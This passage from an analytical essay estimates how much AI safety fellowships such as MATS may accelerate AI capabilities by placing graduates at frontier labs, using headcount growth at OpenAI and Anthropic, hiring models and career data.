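Even a slow drift from safety to capabilities work could matter, though. Suppose a fifth of a programme's graduates join safety teams at frontier labs, and 4% of those still on the teams move to capabilities work each year. After five years, about 18% of them would have moved, adding nearly four percentage points to the share of all graduates doing capabilities work. This drift alone would almost double the nine-fellowship estimate.

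For a technical fellowship, probably 5% to 10% of graduates now do capabilities work at a frontier lab. The lower figure is close to the nine-fellowship estimate, and the higher one follows from MATS's ratio of eight to one. The share who would have done so anyway is closer to guesswork. If about a fifth would otherwise have gone to technology companies, and between a tenth and two-fifths of those would have ended up in capabilities work at a frontier lab, that share is 2% to 8%. Subtracting it from the first share puts c between −0.03 and 0.08. A best guess of 0.03 would mean that three or four people in a cohort of 120 go into capabilities work but would otherwise have done something else.

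## How the growth of lab hiring changed the argument

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so three or four extra people in capabilities work would have been hard to miss. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts its staff at about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Four people would have been nearly 5% of the staff at the start of 2023, but less than 0.1% on that date.

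Growth on this scale has two opposite effects on the argument. It makes each person a smaller part of L, the frontier research workforce. But a lab trying to grow quickly may hire everyone who is good enough. In that case j, the expected number of posts that one more candidate adds, is higher than when the lab had only a few places to fill.

### Headcounts since 2020

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, before Anthropic existed, according to The Information's *Org Charts* page on the company (2026). The new company had 15 to 20 employees as it took shape. The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (2023) gives the first figures from after ChatGPT's release. During 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770.

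OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tetley (2026). The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and OpenAI may well miss the target, so 8,000 is used as an upper limit in the table.

| | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | about 4,500 in March; 8,000 planned for December |
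| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | about 3,000 in May; about 5,300 in September |
| Both | 460 | 1,070 | between 9,800 and 13,300 |

The two companies together are therefore 9 to 12 times as large as in late 2023. Anthropic alone has grown almost 18-fold, which means it has doubled about every eight months. Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee had been there about nine months fits this well. (The May figure for Anthropic looks out of date, since the company would have had to add 2,300 people in under five months.)

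Google DeepMind's hiring is harder to track. Google formed the lab in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, so the lab became much larger without Google hiring anyone. Alphabet, the parent company, reports a single headcount that also includes advertising and cloud computing staff.

L is much smaller than these totals because it leaves out lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. It has probably also grown more slowly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026), OpenAI's new posts are in product development, engineering, research and sales, and some are for specialists who help businesses use its tools. If half the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic did research in late 2023 and a third do now, their combined research workforce has grown from about 500 to between 3,300 and 4,400. If including Google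 DeepMind, Meta and the smaller labs doubles both figures, L was about 1,000 in late 2023 and is now between 6,500 and 9,000. The shares are guesses, so L could easily be half or twice as large.

In 2022, Expert 8 used the 6,000 authors at a conference to measure the size of the whole field. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now employ more people than that, although many of them do no research.

### The supply of candidates

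A doctorate usually takes more than three years, so universities can't have expanded the supply of machine-learning researchers tenfold in that time. The labs must have relied heavily on people who already had the skills or who retrained from software engineering, physics and similar fields. How much the labs lowered their standards to do this depends on how many such people there were.

Interest in safety programmes has grown quickly, though more slowly than Anthropic. In 2023, 381 people who filled in MATS's interest form for the summer cohort said how they had heard of the programme. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, nearly six times as many. An application takes more effort than an interest form, so the increase in interest is probably larger.

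The training programmes have grown less than the labs. MATS had about 157 alumni after its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and it now has 631. The 157 were equal to half of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2023, while the 631 are equal to 12% of its staff today. But other fellowships have multiplied, and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected across the field in 2026, which is not trivial compared with the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add between March and December. The comparison is loose, because many of those fellows study policy and many of OpenAI's new posts are in sales.

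Growth does not seem to have made the fellows weaker. MATS reports that in the four cohorts before summer 2026, mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and mentors rated about 25 to 35% of each cohort as high quality. Mentors may compare fellows with other recent fellows, which would hide a slow decline, but the ratings show no sign of a sharp one.

Lab growth can also allow more graduates to qualify for capabilities jobs. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts, the weakest fellow is half as productive as the hiring bar requires, and one fellow in eight clears it. If the labs fill 10,000 posts from the same pool, the bar falls by slightly more than half, and every fellow clears it. If the pool has also grown sixfold, the bar falls by only about 16%, and about one fellow in five clears it.

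This increases the number of graduates who could do capabilities work, whatever happens to j and L. It doesn't necessarily increase c, because the same lower bar lets in people who never attended a programme, including those who would have gone to a lab without one.

### What ten times as many researchers does to one person's effect

If a graduate is average and no better than the next candidate, the proportional speed-up depends only on j/L for a given s.

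Suppose the labs once had 1,000 researchers and a j of 0.25, so that one recruit in four added a post. Suppose they now have 10,000 researchers and hire almost everyone who is good enough, which raises j to 0.9. These values are illustrative, and the second j is deliberately high. The effect per person falls from 0.25/1,000 to 0.9/10,000, a factor of about 2.8, even though j has more than tripled.

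The table shows what happens if j has risen less than that. It assumes an s of 0.25, the middle of the range suggested for progress as a whole, and counts only people who take capabilities jobs because of a programme.

| Researchers (L) | Posts added per recruit (j) | Time gained per year of progress | Fall in effect per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 33 minutes | – |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 12 minutes | 2.8 times |
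| 10,000 | 0.5 | 7 minutes | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 3 minutes | 10 times |

Because j rarely exceeds 1, it can't keep rising to offset growth in the workforce, L. If j started at 0.25, it can rise fourfold at most, so once L has grown more than fourfold, each ordinary recruit must have a smaller proportional effect than before. The estimates above suggest that L has grown six- to ninefold since late 2023, so the labs have probably passed that point. If j was already 0.5 in 2023, they passed it when L doubled.

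The result also holds for exceptional people, but less strongly. In the model, when the number of posts grows tenfold and the pool stays the same, the best researcher goes from being ten times as productive as the first person to miss out to about 22 times. This supports the critics, because the best researcher becomes harder to replace when labs have to hire less productive people. But that researcher's share of the labs' total output falls from about 0.7% to 0.14% because the labs employ so many more people, which supports the defenders on how much losing one such person would matter.

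### Whether the labs now hire everyone who is good enough

j is high only if a lab hires more people when more good candidates apply. Job advertisements give a little evidence that OpenAI does this. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an automated record of advertisements, listed 749 open jobs at the company on 21 August 2026. One, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been advertised for 3.2 years, and two for engineers who work on data had been advertised for 2.9 years.

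FirstIn suggests that such a long wait means a high bar, poor pay or a lack of willing candidates. Each of these advertisements could also be a standing invitation to apply. To reach 8,000 employees on schedule, OpenAI had to add nearly 90 people a week, enough to fill 749 single vacancies in under nine weeks. At that pace, one vacancy is unlikely to have stayed empty for three years. The company more likely hires under the same heading whenever a good enough person applies, as an employer with threshold hiring would. An outsider can't tell, though, whether the company limits the number of these hires each year.

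Anthropic's spending suggests that salaries do not limit its headcount. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that its compensation costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $1.7 billion, or $106,920 per employee per month. Even if the bill had been that high in each of the first three quarters, it would have been about 15% of Anthropic's $33.24 billion in revenue over that period. The company also has enormous computing costs, but it can probably afford to hire another good engineer when it finds one.

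Each new good candidate is likely to be a net addition if Anthropic is short of them, but changes little if it is instead short of computing power or of experienced people to guide newcomers. The high pay doesn't show which shortage Anthropic has. It could mean that capable people are scarce, or it could attract so many of them that Anthropic turns most away.

A j of 0.9 therefore looks too high for a newly trained engineer, and the evidence does not clearly move it out of the earlier range of 0.1 to 0.5. If j has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, the effect per person has fallen about fivefold in the example with ten times as many researchers. A j of 0.9 is plausible, however, for the specialists a lab is waiting for.

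### More graduates with a smaller effect each

Programmes' total effect can rise while each graduate's effect shrinks. Suppose programmes once sent ten people a year into capabilities work who would not otherwise have done it, and now send 40. With the illustrative values, the ten added 0.25% to the research workforce (10 × 0.25/1,000). The 40 add 0.36% (40 × 0.9/10,000), which is 44% more.

How much the programmes must grow before the total rises depends on j. If j is 0.9, they must send more than 2.8 times as many people as before. If j is 0.5, they must send more than five times as many, and if it has stayed at 0.25, more than ten times as many.

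MATS has roughly quadrupled the size of its cohorts since summer 2022, so its own total effect may have risen if j is now very high, and has probably fallen if j is 0.5 or lower. The total effect of all safety programmes could have changed differently, because there were so few of them a few years ago. If the same fraction of fellows went into capabilities work, a field that has grown from a couple of hundred fellows a year to more than 2,000 would have a larger total effect even with a j of 0.5.

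Training programmes have enough applicants to grow further. About 600 people reached the last stage of selection for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list, so it could have grown by about half by admitting everyone on the list, all of whom it had already judged close to good enough. Mentors are harder to find, which limits how fast any one programme can expand.

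Money may soon be less of a limit. By Cameron's figures, Anthropic's employees held shares and options worth almost $250 billion at the flotation price. If they gave 0.1% of that to safety programmes, the programmes would receive about $250 million, well above the roughly $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Much of the wealth exists only on paper, and nobody knows how much of it employees will donate or to what. But if a large sum went to fellowships, the number of graduates could grow faster than the labs.

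### Two claims that the worry is out of date

In 2023, a reader responding to MATS's reply to its critics told MATS to stop worrying about bringing people into AI. By then, the reader wrote, "everyone knows AI is the best thing to be working on" for anyone who wants money, impact or status. The reader thought a fellowship was unlikely to be why such a person chose the field, so every precaution against drawing people in was counterproductive.

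MATS accepted part of this, agreeing that it was very unlikely to be adding to the excitement about AI. It said this was a large part of why it advertised the summer 2023 cohort more widely, including on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok. It continued to select applicants for concern about catastrophic risk.

The reader was right about interest in AI but too quick to assume that interest led to jobs. At the start of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 460 employees between them. Many people knew that AI was promising, but very few were in a position to work at either company. A fellowship gave participants research experience and a mentor who could vouch for them, neither of which they could get from news about ChatGPT. Because the workforce was so small, someone hired on the strength of a fellowship also had a much larger proportional effect than a similar person would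 have today.

The comment is more persuasive now than when the reader wrote it. Cameron cites an estimate that nearly every Anthropic employee is a millionaire on paper, and an ambitious engineer doesn't need a fellowship to learn that the labs pay well. The labs have also opened many positions, so there are more ways in. Both changes make it more likely that a graduate in a capabilities job would have got one anyway, which lowers c.

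In her 2026 version of the argument, Bergal argues that so many people with no special concern about catastrophe now put money and attention into AI that future acceleration should be much smaller than any in the past. She expects most programmes to add far more to the group working on catastrophic risks than to AI progress.

The headcounts suggest that a typical graduate's effect has probably fallen several-fold since late 2023, and by more since 2020. Hardly anything a fellowship does today could match the community's part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a graduate who founds a lab should usually change the overall pace of AI development less than those founders did, because a new lab now has several large competitors.

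Asya Bergal's claim is less secure for all the programmes combined. In her original post, she argues that many recent recruits at organisations such as Apollo Research, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead capacity-building organisations, and would do more good there. If many people took that advice, there would be many more graduates, and the combined acceleration could grow even if her forecast for the typical programme were right.

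A small acceleration might also do more damage now than a larger one did in 2020. Expert 8, writing in 2022, accepted faster progress only at that time. If the critical period is now close, researchers may urgently need each extra week, and losing a day in 2027 could matter more than losing a week in 2020. Headcounts and hiring figures don't measure how much more.

The growth of the labs may explain why someone from MATS now puts the break-even figure at about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, up from MATS's 5 to 10 in 2023. If the labs' workforce were ten times as large and nothing else had changed, the 2023 figure would rise to between 50 and 100. But the safety field has also grown, so one more safety researcher is presumably worth less than in 2023, which would lower the figure. If that value has fallen by a factor of four, for example, the break-even figure would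 be between about 12 and 25.

A reader of Bergal's post defended MATS with a ratio instead. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group (a split the reader considered very pessimistic), the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This is a good argument if only the balance between the two groups matters. If speed also matters, the 500 extra capabilities researchers count against MATS. With an s of 0.25 and nobody displaced, they would speed up progress by about 1.25%, or four and a half days a year. A critic would have to show that this speedup does enough harm to outweigh the good done by a 50% larger safety field, which seems hard unless most of the added safety work is poor.

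### Junior engineers and specialists

Most fellowships train people near the start of their research careers, so the labs' growth matters to spillover mainly if it creates jobs for them. Junior technical posts are a shrinking share of Anthropic's hiring, which suggests that junior researchers have benefited less than others from the growth. But the number of these posts may have risen even as their share fell. To illustrate with invented shares, if juniors were a fifth of the 215 people Anthropic added in 2023, there were 43 of them. If they were a twentieth of 2,500 new employees, there would be 125.

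The jobs OpenAI has advertised longest seem to call for experience. Besides the two data posts, they include jobs for engineers who work on collective communication (the software that lets thousands of chips exchange results during training) and for engineers who manage the power that large computing systems use. Few people learn either skill on a 12-week fellowship. Someone who already knows this work and takes a fellowship to move into safety is a much better candidate, and the lab would probably count that person as an addition to its staff.

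Two of the ten oldest advertisements are for safety researchers, one in robustness and safety training and one in alignment. If they too are standing invitations, OpenAI may hire any safety researcher who meets its standard, and a fellow who meets it would add to the number of people doing safety work there. The labs' growth would then raise j for safety posts as well as for capabilities posts. A fellow good enough for either would be a net addition to whichever they chose, so their choice would matter more than it did when posts were few.

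MATS's career data are a rough check on whether the growth in lab hiring has opened more jobs to its recent fellows. The share in capabilities work rose from 1.4% in the 2024 survey to about 10% in the later data, as one would expect if it had. But some of the increase must come from the survey's low response rate and from older alumni having had more time to change jobs.

Growth has most likely given recent graduates more openings, but not a proportionate share of them. A new fellow whose main skills are writing and running experiments faces more competition from AI agents than a similar fellow did in 2023, but also has more employers to apply to.

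### New companies competing for the same people

Meta's superintelligence group and Thinking Machines Lab began bidding for researchers in 2025. In 2026, four longtime leaders of Google Brain left Google and founded a start-up, as InfoMoney's *Após 'fuga de cérebros', Google reorganiza a casa na área de IA* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes Google moving its AI leadership to Mountain View after delays and departures, with some London staff leaving.

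Moves like these mostly redistribute people who already work at the frontier, so they change L very little. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of researchers who leave Google DeepMind go to Anthropic. The newsletter is a minor source, so the exact share deserves little weight, but it is consistent with the many individual cases.

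New companies can still raise j, because displaced candidates can join them. Suppose a recruit has a 30% chance of adding a post at any one lab. If half of the displaced candidates join another frontier lab, the earlier chain formula gives a j of 0.46. If a few new labs raise that share to 80%, j rises to 0.68, even though no lab has changed how it hires. The labs as a group then gain almost 50% more from each graduate of the same quality.

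That reasoning assumes the new companies have room for juniors. A start-up that hires four senior people from Google leaves Google with four fewer people who could supervise newcomers, and it may want only a small staff of specialists itself for its first year or two. Competition for senior researchers can therefore reduce the number of juniors the labs can take on for a while. Many AI start-ups also build products on other companies' models and never train a frontier model themselves, so their posts don't count towards L.

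Anthropic's IPO may produce more founders. Cameron cites an estimate of up to 2,800 employees with more than $10 million each and 600 early employees with more than $100 million each. They could retire, pay for safety research or start a company. If an experienced researcher retires, L falls until Anthropic finds someone comparable, and recent fellows seldom are. If the researcher founds a lab instead, it will need people who can run experiments and are willing to join an unknown company. Some of them may be fellows Anthropic turned down.
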